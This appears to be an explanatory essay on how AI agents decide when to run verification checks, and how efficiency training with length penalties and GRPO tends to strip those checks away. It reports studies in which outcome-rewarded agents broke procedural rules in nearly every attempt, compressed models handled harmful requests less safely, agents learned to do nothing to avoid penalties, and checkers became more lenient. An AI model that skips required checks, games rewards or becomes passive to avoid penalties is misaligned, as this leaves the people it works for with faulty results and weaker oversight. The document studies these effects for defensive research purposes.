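Take an agent that prepares a company's monthly pay file. One file in ten is wrong at first, and a wrong file costs the company $2,000 to put right. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the checks never damage a correct file and that the agent repairs every error they find. The agent can use three checks:

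- A program compares the file with the staff records. It costs $1 and catches 80% of errors.
- A different model reviews the file for $2. It would catch 70% of all errors, but it catches only half of those that the program missed, because some errors are hard for both.
- The same model reviews the file again for another $2. It catches only 5% of the errors that it missed the first time.

| Pass | Chance of an error before it (p) | Share of remaining errors it catches | Average saving | Cost | Decision |
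|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 10% | 80% | $160 | $1 | Run it |
| Model's review | 2.2% | 50% | $22 | $2 | Run it |
| Second review | 1.1% | 5% | $1.10 | $2 | Stop |

In 10,000 files, the program catches 800 of the 1,000 errors, leaving 200 wrong files among the 9,200 that pass. The review catches 100 of those 200, and the second review would catch 5 more.

The last pass adds little, more because it repeats an earlier check than because the risk has already fallen. If the second review could catch 70% of the remaining errors, it would save about $15 and be well worth running. An agent that treated all three checks as independent would run it, and would then estimate the chance of an error at 0.2% when it was really about 1%. Asking a payroll clerk who could catch 60% of the remaining errors would cost $8 in time and save about $13, so the agent should do that instead of repeating the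 review.

These figures apply only while the checks pass. When a check finds an error, the agent should fix it and rerun any earlier check whose result the repair could have changed. The error may also be a sign of others. If the same check keeps failing after several repairs, the agent probably doesn't understand the problem and should try another approach or ask someone.

The rule can also stop too early if the agent considers checks only one at a time. A shop might decline an expensive order unless the agent has confirmed both the address and the buyer's identity. Neither check would change that decision by itself, so each looks worthless, but together they could lead the shop to accept the order. In a test on development data, Wang and colleagues' gate let through only 17% of the safe actions when it evaluated each check separately, and all of them when it could also consider pairs. It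 allowed no harmful actions either way. Considering pairs raised the average cost of checking from 0.06 units to 1.2.

### A database migration from start to finish

The following invented example combines these decisions. An online shop has two million customer records with phone numbers typed in many formats. Its agent has to copy the numbers into a new column in a standard format, switch the shop's software to the new column, and delete the old one.

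| Step | Can the shop undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | Yes | Ask the manager which database to change and what else uses the old column |
| Write the script | Yes | None while writing, then automated tests |
| Rehearse on a full copy | Yes | Compare all the numbers before and after |
| Fill the new column | Yes | Compare a sample every 200 batches |
| Switch the software over | Yes | Send one test delivery message, then keep the old column for two weeks |
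| Delete the old column | No | Confirm all five points, get a second model's review and ask the manager to approve |
| Report the result | Mostly | Compare the figures with the log |

The manager tells the agent that only the shop's own software uses the old column. The agent then writes the script without checking each line, because mistakes are easy to fix at this stage. One of the tests requires every digit in the old number to appear in the new one. It fails on numbers with an extension, so the agent repairs the script and reruns all the tests.

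In the shop's records, 7% of scripts that pass their tests are still wrong, and a rehearsal on a full copy catches nine in ten of those. This script passes the rehearsal, so the chance that it is wrong is now 0.75%. The agent could pay $3 for another model to review the script, which would catch about a third of the remaining errors. But the old column is still there, so an error would cost only about $500 in rework. The agent skips the review because it would save only $1.25 on average, less than its $3 price.

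The agent fills the new column in 2,000 batches of 1,000 records. Based on past work, each batch has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of something going wrong and spoiling the batches that follow. A check takes as much work as ten batches, so the best spacing between checks is √(2 × 10 / 0.0005), or 200 batches. The agent makes ten checks, and all pass.

The shop then uses the new column for two weeks without complaints. Deleting the old column is different from the earlier steps because it could lose good phone numbers, which would cost the shop about $50,000. The review that the agent skipped is now worth its $3 cost. Even if two weeks of trouble-free use have cut the chance of an error to a tenth of what it was, the review would save about $12 on average.

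The review finds no problems, and the agent goes through the five points. The target is right, and the command affects only one column. The manager approved the deletion in the original plan, but that was two weeks ago, before anyone had seen the results, so the agent will ask again. It has restored last night's backup on a spare machine, and the backup works.

The agent compares the two columns once more to make sure its information is current. Twelve customers have a newer number in the old column, because the call centre uses a separate program that still writes there. The manager didn't know about this. None of the earlier checks could have found the problem, because the tests and the rehearsal covered only the script, and the twelve changes came after the agent had filled the new column.

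The agent doesn't delete anything. It reports the twelve records to the manager, who has the call centre's program changed. The agent copies the newer numbers across and waits another week. It then compares the columns again, makes and restores a new backup, and asks for approval. It doesn't repeat the script's tests or the second model's review, because the script hasn't changed. The columns now match, the manager approves, and the agent deletes the old column. It takes the figures for its report from the log. The shop keeps the backup until it is sure that nobody needs the old numbers.

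## How training for efficiency removes checks

In the database migration, the agent skipped a $3 review when an error would cost $500 and ran it when an error would cost $50,000. A model can't learn to make that distinction from an outcome reward with a length penalty, because the reward is the same however much a mistake costs.

### What a length penalty charges for a check

The earlier reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0001 for each token. A model that is right 90% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens earns 0.80 on average. A 500-token check subtracts another 0.05, so it increases the average reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If the check raises accuracy to 96%, the average reward rises to 0.81 and training reinforces the check. At only 91%, the average reward falls to 0.76 and training gradually removes it.

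This reward is the earlier rule for when to check, with the loss L fixed at 1 and the cost k at 0.05. A 500-token check costs about 2 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price. Because the reward sets the cost of a check at 5% of the loss from a wrong answer, it implicitly treats every wrong answer as a 40-cent loss. If a wrong price quote actually costs $3,000, a check that raises accuracy by one point saves $30 on average, but training still removes it.

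Training for efficiency discourages checks for rare errors even more. The shipping agent's address lookup prevents a mistake in one order in 500. If the lookup takes 100 tokens, their use lowers the reward by 0.01, while preventing mistakes raises it by an average of 0.002. In the shop, the same lookup costs one cent and saves an average of 12 cents per order.

A model can learn from this reward to check more when an error is more likely. If a check raises accuracy by 10 points on contracts and half a point on memos, and the model can tell them apart, training will keep the check for contracts. But the reward won't teach the model to check more when an error would do more harm, unless harmful errors are also more common.

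A smaller penalty would help, but it would also do less to discourage useless text. If the penalty were less than 0.00002 per token, training would keep the check that raises accuracy by one point, but 500 tokens of aimless repetition would be penalized by less than 0.01.

### When every attempt succeeds

The calculation so far uses averages over many tasks. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts at a single task. The algorithm scores each attempt, then calculates its advantage by subtracting the group's average score and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

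In the example below, a model attempts a task four times and runs a 500-token check only in the fourth attempt. The check finds no errors. The table compares a group of four correct attempts with a group in which the third attempt is wrong.

| Attempt | Reward if all are right | Advantage | Reward if the third is wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.58 | 0.90 | +0.62 |
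| 2: 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.58 | 0.90 | +0.62 |
| 3: 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.58 | −0.10 | −1.73 |
| 4: 1,500 tokens, with a check | 0.85 | −1.73 | 0.85 | +0.50 |

If one of the four attempts fails, training mostly discourages that attempt and still encourages the checked one. If all four succeed, training discourages only the checked attempt, as strongly as it discouraged the wrong answer in the other group.

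An identity in Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explains why. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ a second signal and β its weight, so that the total reward R is O + βΦ. Within a group of attempts:

**Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)**

Var is the variance between attempts, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. GRPO learns only from differences within the group, so it learns nothing if Var(R) is zero.

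With a length penalty, Φ is minus the number of tokens. If every attempt is right, O is always 1, so its variance is zero. Its covariance with length is also zero, because a constant can't rise or fall with anything. What remains is:

**Var(R) = β²·Var(Φ)**

All the differences between the attempts now come from their length. In the group with one wrong answer, by contrast, Var(O) is 0.1875 and the length term is about 0.0005.

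If a model skips a check on work that already looks correct, nothing goes wrong and its score improves. Training therefore rewards brevity, with no opposing penalty, on the same tasks that protective checks are meant for. Rasmussen described a similar drift in organisations.

### How normalising makes this worse

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the developer's control over the strength of the penalty. In an all-correct group, making the penalty ten times weaker shrinks both the reward differences and the standard deviation to a tenth of their size, so the advantages stay the same. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out this cancellation in *APR*. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem that the division amplifies groups whose rewards barely differ.

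Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make a check much harder to keep. Suppose one attempt in every group of four includes the check. On most tasks all four attempts are right, but on a few only the checked one is. Without the division, the checked attempt scores 0.0375 below the group average when all four are right and 0.7125 above it when only the checked one is. Training then favors the check if it prevents failure on more than 5% of tasks, as before. With the division, those two figures become −1.73 and +1.73, so the check would have to prevent failure on more than half of all tasks. The effect is smaller with real attempts because they also differ in length for other reasons.

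Groups with identical outcomes are common. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computing several training methods need, and estimates that about half of the groups for one small maths model would be too easy or too hard to use. The DAPO method drops groups in which the attempts are all correct or all wrong, and Chang and colleagues use it with their length penalty. Dropping these groups removes the distortion, but the model then learns nothing about checking from the tasks it always gets right.

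The distortion can remain when nearly every attempt succeeds. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group in which 15 of 16 attempts are right. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so some correct answers of above-average length may receive negative ones. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, this would happen to a right answer about 670 tokens longer than the others. The paper recommends a penalty weak enough not to discourage a right answer of average length, but acknowledges that this can fail when every attempt is right.

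Hard tasks also come with pressure to be brief. Some rewards subtract for length only when the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows that failed attempts then lower the average length that right answers are compared with, because they count as zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and those 4 average 1,000 tokens, the comparison is with 250 tokens, so a right answer of average length counts as 750 tokens too long. Its advantage is usually still positive, because most of the group failed.

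### What models stop doing

Models trained for brevity check less. *AALC* (2025) tracked four habits in maths traces during training with length control: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and listing cases. All four declined as answers became shorter. In an example from *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a model reached the right answer, 116, and then rechecked it seven times. One version of the training reduced this to three rechecks, and another to none.

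Removing seven rechecks of the same sum is probably an improvement, but researchers often define waste so broadly that it includes every check that confirms a right answer. A good protective check does that almost every time. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey the field's measures, including outcome efficiency, the share of a response's tokens that the model has used when it first reaches the right answer. If a model gets there in 500 tokens and then spends 100 on a check, its efficiency drops from 100% to 83%, however good the check is. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) goes further and suppresses confirmatory reflections while the model generates its training attempts, though only in attempts that end in a right answer, to avoid interfering with learning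 from wrong ones.

Habits learned on maths problems can also spread to other work. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalised length only on maths problems that a model had already mastered, and only when its reasoning was longer than its own correct solutions required. Despite this careful targeting, the model became briefer on all tasks, and the effect carried over to agents that use tools. The paper presents this as a benefit, and it does reduce computing costs. But a model could also learn brevity on maths problems, where a mistake loses one mark, and apply it to tasks where a mistake sends a payment to the wrong account.

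A check that disappears completely may be hard to recover. GRPO can reinforce only what the model does in at least some of its attempts. If no attempt includes the check, GRPO can't compare attempts with and without it, even on a task where the check would have prevented a failure.

### Evidence of harm

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested whether models with compressed reasoning lose anything that accuracy scores don't show. They compared each compressed model with its original. The clearest loss came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning had taught it to keep to a requested length:

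| Test | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is better) | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy on questions in 29 languages | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 75.8% | 79.0% |

After compression, the model was 10 percentage points less likely to handle a harmful request safely, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that compression had improved it.

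The results varied widely by method and model. The same kind of compression barely changed how a smaller model responded to harmful requests, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions it recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. That drop is closer to a lost check, because recognising an unanswerable question requires the model to compare it with the text it was given. A method Zeng and colleagues designed to preserve safe behaviour shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses, and on one model it raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. They conclude that shorter reasoning doesn't by itself make a model less trustworthy, and that the method matters a great deal. The additional training may also have weakened the refusals through something other than shorter reasoning, since earlier research found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

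In an experiment by He and colleagues, a length penalty made a model less accurate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with a plain outcome reward, then repeated the training with a penalty for answers that ran into the last 4,000 tokens of the permitted length. The first model reached 55% on the 2024 AIME, and the second levelled off at 50%. The penalty also made the model's attempts less varied. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's choices are, fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 without the penalty. The researchers think the model settled on short answers before training had found what worked.

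The penalty may not have been needed, because without it the model's answers still shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 during the first 1,000 training steps. But the comparison covers only one small model, one subject and one kind of penalty, and He and colleagues note that the same penalty had worked in DAPO's original setting.

Zeng and colleagues measured the models' final behavior, and He and colleagues measured accuracy. Neither study measured protective checks, so we can't tell whether losing them contributed to either result.

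Li and Shi trained small models on simulated system administration and customer service tasks with rules such as confirming a precondition before acting and reading something before changing it. An agent could break these rules and still complete the task. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agents learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. This shows that an outcome reward may provide no incentive to make such checks, in which case even a small length penalty would favour skipping them. The training included no length penalty, so the result isn't evidence that efficiency training removes the checks.

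### The case for shorter reasoning

Developers have good reasons to shorten reasoning. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) cites models that used over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", which would cost 40 cents at Fable's price. Long reasoning can also prevent a model from answering at all. Chang and colleagues found that 23.2% of the traces a small model failed to finish within 8,192 tokens already contained the right answer.

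Many rechecks in such traces accomplish little. In Chang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the same model's first complete answer matched its final one 95.78% of the time. The text after the first answer took up 39.8% of the reasoning when the final answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong, so the model rechecked wrong answers at similar length without fixing them. They therefore penalised only the text after the first complete answer, not checks of intermediate steps. This shortened the small model's reasoning by 52.8% and improved its accuracy by 16.3%.

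Earlier training may have added some of these habits without much benefit. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to think at length consistently increased self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressions of uncertainty. Well-calibrated confidence was much more closely associated with right answers than these behaviours were, and expressing uncertainty was often unrelated to being right or even associated with wrong answers.

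### Adaptive and stepwise penalties

Newer methods try to remove only the reasoning that a model doesn't need. Xiang and colleagues multiply the length penalty by the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The penalty per token is therefore 16 times as large for a problem the model solves in all 16 attempts as for one it solves only once. Their small maths model used about half as many tokens with little loss of accuracy, and it used over five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones.

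This is sensible if all errors are equally harmful, because the success rate directly estimates 1 − p. But it puts the heaviest penalty on work that is nearly always right, regardless of how much harm a rare failure would do.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in each trace and reduces the reward for right answers that contain more of them than other right answers do. A second penalty covers length. Together, the penalties subtract at most 0.2, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Yu and colleagues used a method that compares each attempt with the average of the others, and avoided GRPO because length penalties can make it collapse abruptly.

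Across five sets of maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 53.1% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.0% and 2.7 points. The larger model also improved slightly on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its answers there were 41% shorter.

Cutting reflection seems to have improved accuracy more than cutting length did. When Yu and colleagues removed the reflection penalty and kept a fixed length penalty, answers were even shorter, but the gain in accuracy fell from 5.8 points to 1.4. This is the best evidence that much of the rechecking in small models is harmful. Some of the improvement may have come from finishing within the 16,000-token limit, since the original model averaged over 12,000 tokens on the hardest problems. The word count is also a crude measure of reflection, because a "wait"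 that leads to a correction counts the same as one that doesn't.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a reasoning trace into steps, rather than counting words, and measures how much each step raises the model's confidence in the correct answer, which is available during training. If a right answer is longer than the median right answer in its group, the method divides a penalty among its steps, with larger shares for those that raised confidence less. Only 4% of steps produced a large gain in confidence.

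Each step's share of the penalty is proportional to e^(−g/τ), where g is the step's gain and τ controls how unequal the shares are. If a trace has three steps with gains of 2, 1 and 0, and τ is 1, the steps receive 9%, 24% and 67% of the penalty. If the third step is a check that confirms an answer the model was already sure of, that check receives about two thirds of the penalty.

In Li and colleagues' tests on six maths, science and programming benchmarks, a small model's reasoning became 56.3% shorter and its average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. A larger model used half as many tokens and its average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%, although it did slightly worse on the programming problems.

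These gains are strong evidence against keeping every recheck. But like the maths benchmarks discussed earlier, these tests count every error equally, so they can't show whether a method has removed the few checks that prevent serious errors.

### Effort settings, price and latency

Companies can also reduce checking without retraining a model. Many products have an effort setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Lower effort saves money and time, but one setting usually applies to a whole session, so it covers both renaming a variable and deleting a database.

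In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the model had sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default. In April, Anthropic restored the high default and called the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff".

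Fortune (2026) reported that people with the Pro version of Cowork (another Anthropic agent) or the desktop version of Claude could not change the default at the time. A user may be willing to pay for more checking because they would bear the loss from a mistake, but the company decides whether they have that option.

Instructions to be brief can have a similar effect. In April, Anthropic told its coding agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final response. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. After users complained, the company ran broader tests, and two models' scores dropped 3% on one of them. It removed the instruction four days after introducing it. Anthropic didn't report whether the models had checked less, so the drop could have had another cause.

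One developer's logs may show what less thinking looks like in practice. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analysed 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code. Between early February and mid-March, the agent went from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Reading a file before editing it is preparation rather than a check, but skipping either leads to similar mistakes, such as edits that break the surrounding code.

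The cause can't be determined from the logs, because the developer had moved from a few sessions at a time to ten or more, on more projects, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. The head of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed part of the analysis, saying that one change it had linked to the decline only hid the model's reasoning from view. He confirmed two other changes. In February, the newest model began setting its own thinking time, and in March the default effort dropped to medium, which the company considered the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. Much of the decline in reading came before the March change, so the lower default can't explain all of it.

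## Training methods that keep useful checks

Training with a reward that deducts for every token and treats all errors alike will tend to remove the shipping agent's address lookup. Developers can change what the reward measures, train checking as a separate skill, or move the check into the harness. Each of the six methods below can go wrong because training reinforces whatever scores well, and a step that only resembles a check may score as well as a real one.

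### Weighting errors by their cost

The simplest change is to subtract the actual loss from the reward whenever the work is wrong. Suppose a 500-token check costs two cents and lowers the chance of an error by one percentage point. On a contract where an error would cost $3,000, the check saves $30 on average, so training keeps it, but on a memo where an error would cost $1, it saves only one cent, so training removes it. The model must be able to tell contracts from memos, but it can learn to check contracts even if errors are no more common in them.

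A company that can't put a price on each error can limit the number of errors instead:

**minimise average tokens, subject to error rate ≤ cap**

The usual way to train with such a limit is to turn it into a price. The model then minimises:

**average tokens + λ × (error rate − cap)**

Here λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for one error, measured in tokens. The training program raises λ while the error rate is above the cap and lowers it, though never below zero, while the rate is under the cap.

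The reward in the last section set the penalty for one error equal to the penalty for using 10,000 tokens. Suppose an agent gets 2% of price quotes wrong, and a 500-token check would halve that. The check prevents an average of 0.01 errors per quote, which offsets only 100 of the 500 tokens it uses, so training removes it.

If the company caps errors at 1.2%, however, λ rises while the agent skips the check. Once λ passes 50,000, the benefit of the check outweighs the 500 tokens it uses, and training starts to favour it. The agent ends up checking about 80% of quotes, or fewer if it can identify the risky ones. If the cap were 2.5%, λ would fall to zero and the agent would stop checking.

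*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) uses an objective of this kind. It shrinks the token budget for each question as long as the model's expected reward stays above a threshold. *Leash* (2025) uses similar mathematics but constrains length instead, so its multiplier holds the model to a token target and doesn't limit errors. Zhu and Li also describe simpler methods, such as adjusting the length penalty during training according to the model's current accuracy. These methods all count every error equally, so a company would need to replace the error rate with the average loss from errors to preserve checks that catch rare, expensive mistakes.

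Chang and colleagues object that methods based on total length can't distinguish redundant text from necessary steps. A cap doesn't solve this, but it corrects some of the damage. If training cuts a necessary check, the error rate rises, and so does λ.

Both versions need changes to the training algorithm, because comparing each attempt only with others at the same task still penalises checks whenever every attempt succeeds. Developers can compare rewards across many tasks or stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

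Rare errors are also hard to count. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 graded results with no errors. The cap also covers only errors the grader finds, so a model can meet it by producing mistakes the grader accepts.

### Rewarding the evidence behind an answer

An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, which scores each decision by the evidence the agent had at the time.

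In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If the agent guesses cup 4, an outcome reward gives it 1 or 0 depending on luck. The new method scores that guess −7.42 even if it is right, and scores lifting either remaining cup about zero.

These scores come from an ideal player, which the researchers call the teacher. The simulator has the rules of the game built in, so it can calculate the exact probability of each answer after every step. The teacher uses these probabilities to look ahead and compare answering now with gathering more evidence. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would make the same move. A score of −7.42 means the teacher would guess here about once in 1,700 times.

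The teacher answers once the evidence is enough to determine the answer. If the agent takes another step anyway, its reward drops only slightly for the delay. The reward therefore penalizes stopping too soon much more than checking once too often.

Sin and colleagues trained three small image-reading models on seven kinds of game, then tested them on new games of the same kinds and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, one that involved exploring a large picture through a small window and one made up of household tasks for a simulated robot. Their training raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. It also reduced the share of answers that came too early from between 76% and 87%, depending on the model, to between 44% and 46%. Training with outcome rewards instead lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point under GRPO and 5.1 points under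 PPO, an older training algorithm.

Before each move, the researchers had the models list the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list had several answers, the untrained models guessed anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

The training didn't make the models better at interpreting evidence. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and the share of games they answered wrongly despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. The models also didn't learn to notice when looking further was pointless. They ended 19% of the first set of games without an answer, compared with 7% before training, almost always in Minesweeper. When the penalty for delay is so small, a model can avoid a bad score by continuing to look.

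Asking a model to state its doubts accurately could not replace rewarding its decisions. Accuracy did not improve when the researchers also rewarded the list of possible answers. After this change, one model playing the main games answered on 95% of the turns where it listed only one answer but the evidence still allowed several.

The method requires a simulator with exact probabilities. That is feasible for games and some simulated jobs, but not for work like checking contracts, because nobody can list every way a contract might be wrong. The training did carry over to the household tasks, for which the researchers had no exact probabilities, so a company might be able to train an agent in a simulator and use it elsewhere. This would need testing, because the models were small and the household tasks were still simulated.

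### Penalising forbidden steps and crediting required ones

Code can check whether an agent looked up an account before paying into it, though it often can't determine whether the agent has enough evidence. Li and Shi build their method on rules that code can check. A program examines each action, subtracts a penalty if the action breaks a rule, and adds a credit if the agent completes a required step. The agent still receives the usual outcome reward.

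Penalizing attempts that skip a compulsory check can reverse what happens when every attempt succeeds. In the earlier group of four right answers, training discouraged only the attempt with a check. If the check is compulsory and skipping it lowers the reward by 0.10, the rewards for the three unchecked attempts fall from 0.90 to 0.80, below the checked attempt's 0.85. The checked attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and the others have −0.58.

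Li and Shi tested a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks that require real shell commands, with a penalty for destructive ones such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 per task with an outcome reward to 0.66 with the penalty. The model also took about 13 productive actions per task instead of 4, so it had not become passive. But it completed only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without, so the experiment can't show how the penalty would affect a capable agent. On simpler simulated jobs, the method kept success high and removed almost all violations of rules such as verifying a precondition before acting.

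A model trained only with penalties can learn to do nothing, because doing nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. In a theorem-proving experiment, they penalised failed steps and gave no reward for finishing a proof, and success fell to almost zero in all three runs. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a risky action had a similar effect even when the agent was also rewarded for the outcome, because it could comply by avoiding those actions.

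Their design rules are meant to prevent this:

- Penalise a specific bad action, and never a lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct step.
- Make sure the model sometimes takes the correct step, and choose a step that is hard to fake.

The last rule matters for checks that earlier training has removed. In one task, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change silently failed. The model never read the access file, so rewards could not reinforce that step, and every method that relied only on rewards scored zero. Adding a single demonstration raised the success rate on new tasks to 100%.

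Even a well-chosen extra reward can cause problems if it stays in place too long. In one set of tasks, agents drifted towards long runs padded with compliant steps, so Li and Shi recommend phasing out the extra rewards once the agent reliably follows the rules.

In a customer service test, replacing the coded rules with a model's judgement didn't work. The judge, a copy of the agent, detected every violation, and only about 6% of its alarms were false. But agents trained on its verdicts still averaged 0.94 violations per task and completed none of the tasks. Agents trained with the coded rules averaged 0.38 violations and completed 33%. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false alarms.

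### Pricing a check by whether it was needed

A fixed rule requires the same check every time, even when the answer is already obvious. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, train a model to decide for itself when a check is needed. Their model, the judge, looks at screenshots of another agent's work on a computer and decides whether the task succeeded. If it is unsure, it can send a second model, the probe, to inspect the computer. The reward depends on the verdict and on whether the judge used the probe:

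| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge would be right without the probe with probability q, its average reward for deciding immediately is q − 0.7(1 − q), or 1.7q − 0.7. A perfect probe always gives a reward of 0.7, so it is worth using only if q is below about 82%. If the judge is right 90% of the time after probing, the average reward for probing is 0.6, and the threshold falls to about 76%.

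Those thresholds may suit ordinary office tasks, but they are too low for payments. If the penalty for a wrong verdict without the probe were 20 instead of 0.7, a perfect probe would be worth using whenever q was below 98.6%. A company could set this penalty separately for each kind of task.

Under this schedule, an unresolved verdict also scores lower than a wrong one. This discourages the judge from using up its probes without deciding, but it means that even a wild guess always scores better than admitting uncertainty. An agent allowed to decline an order or ask a manager would need a different reward.

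The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the true outcome in 74.1% of cases, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. GPT-5.4, a much larger model that had only instructions and two examples, agreed in 68.7%. The trained judge also used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens. It had trained only on desktop tasks, so its skill carried over to mobile and web tasks.

Much of the improvement came from choosing better checks. One task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, and stopped when the probe found one.

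Under this schedule, a probe that reveals nothing can still raise the judge's average reward. After such a probe, the judge is still right with probability q, and its average reward is q − 0.3. That is higher than its average reward without probing whenever q is below 57%, because probing reduces the penalty for being wrong. Wang and colleagues saw no clear sign of this problem. Their trained judge directed 61.9% of its probe actions at relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4, and spent less time scrolling or waiting during probes. But a developer who uses a similar reward should watch for checks that never change the verdict.

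The method also needs the true outcome of every training task. Wang and colleagues had programs that could test the computer's final state, but many real jobs have no such programs.

### Training checking as a skill of its own

The methods above teach a model when to check, but a model may also be bad at checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to solve maths problems did little to improve its judgement of its own solutions.

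They therefore trained models only to judge answers. In each round, the model solved some problems and a program marked its answers. The model then received a problem and one of its own answers to it, and earned a reward if it correctly judged whether that answer was right. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved everything would be correct only half the time.

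These models became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter:

| Parameters | Accuracy if trained to solve | Accuracy if trained to judge | Tokens if trained to solve | Tokens if trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

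The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens, even though the researchers never penalised length. They think it learned to recognise when a check was needed and so made fewer pointless ones. If that is right, teaching a model when to check may be an alternative to a length penalty.

The researchers also tested whether the training helped with planted errors. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had another model insert mistakes, and asked the 7-billion-parameter models to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the original model or the one trained to solve, which did barely better than the original.

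Alternating between training to solve problems and training to judge solutions gave the best overall accuracy, 40.3% for the largest model. But the extra training takes more computing, and the study covered only small models and maths. Training to judge may also improve judgement less in larger models. When the models judged another model's solutions, the smallest scored 16 percentage points higher after training to judge than after training to solve, while the largest scored less than one point higher.

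A model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers may raise too many false alarms in ordinary work. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In training, 89% of its alarms are correct, but if only 5% of real work is wrong, that share falls to 30%. The developer should adjust the model's confidence to match the real error rate or confirm each alarm before changing anything.

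### When the checker becomes too lenient

Rewarding only the final answer can make a built-in checker worse. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny models to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles, checking each step and retrying it if the check failed. In multiplication, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward improved accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, and the models rejected fewer correct steps. But they also accepted more wrong steps, so the checker had become more lenient without getting better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

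The explanation is that rejecting a correct step uses up limited computing. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, r the share of right steps that the check rejects, and a the share of wrong steps that it accepts. In a simplified model, Yu and colleagues show that the average number of attempts per accepted step is:

**1 / (μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a)**

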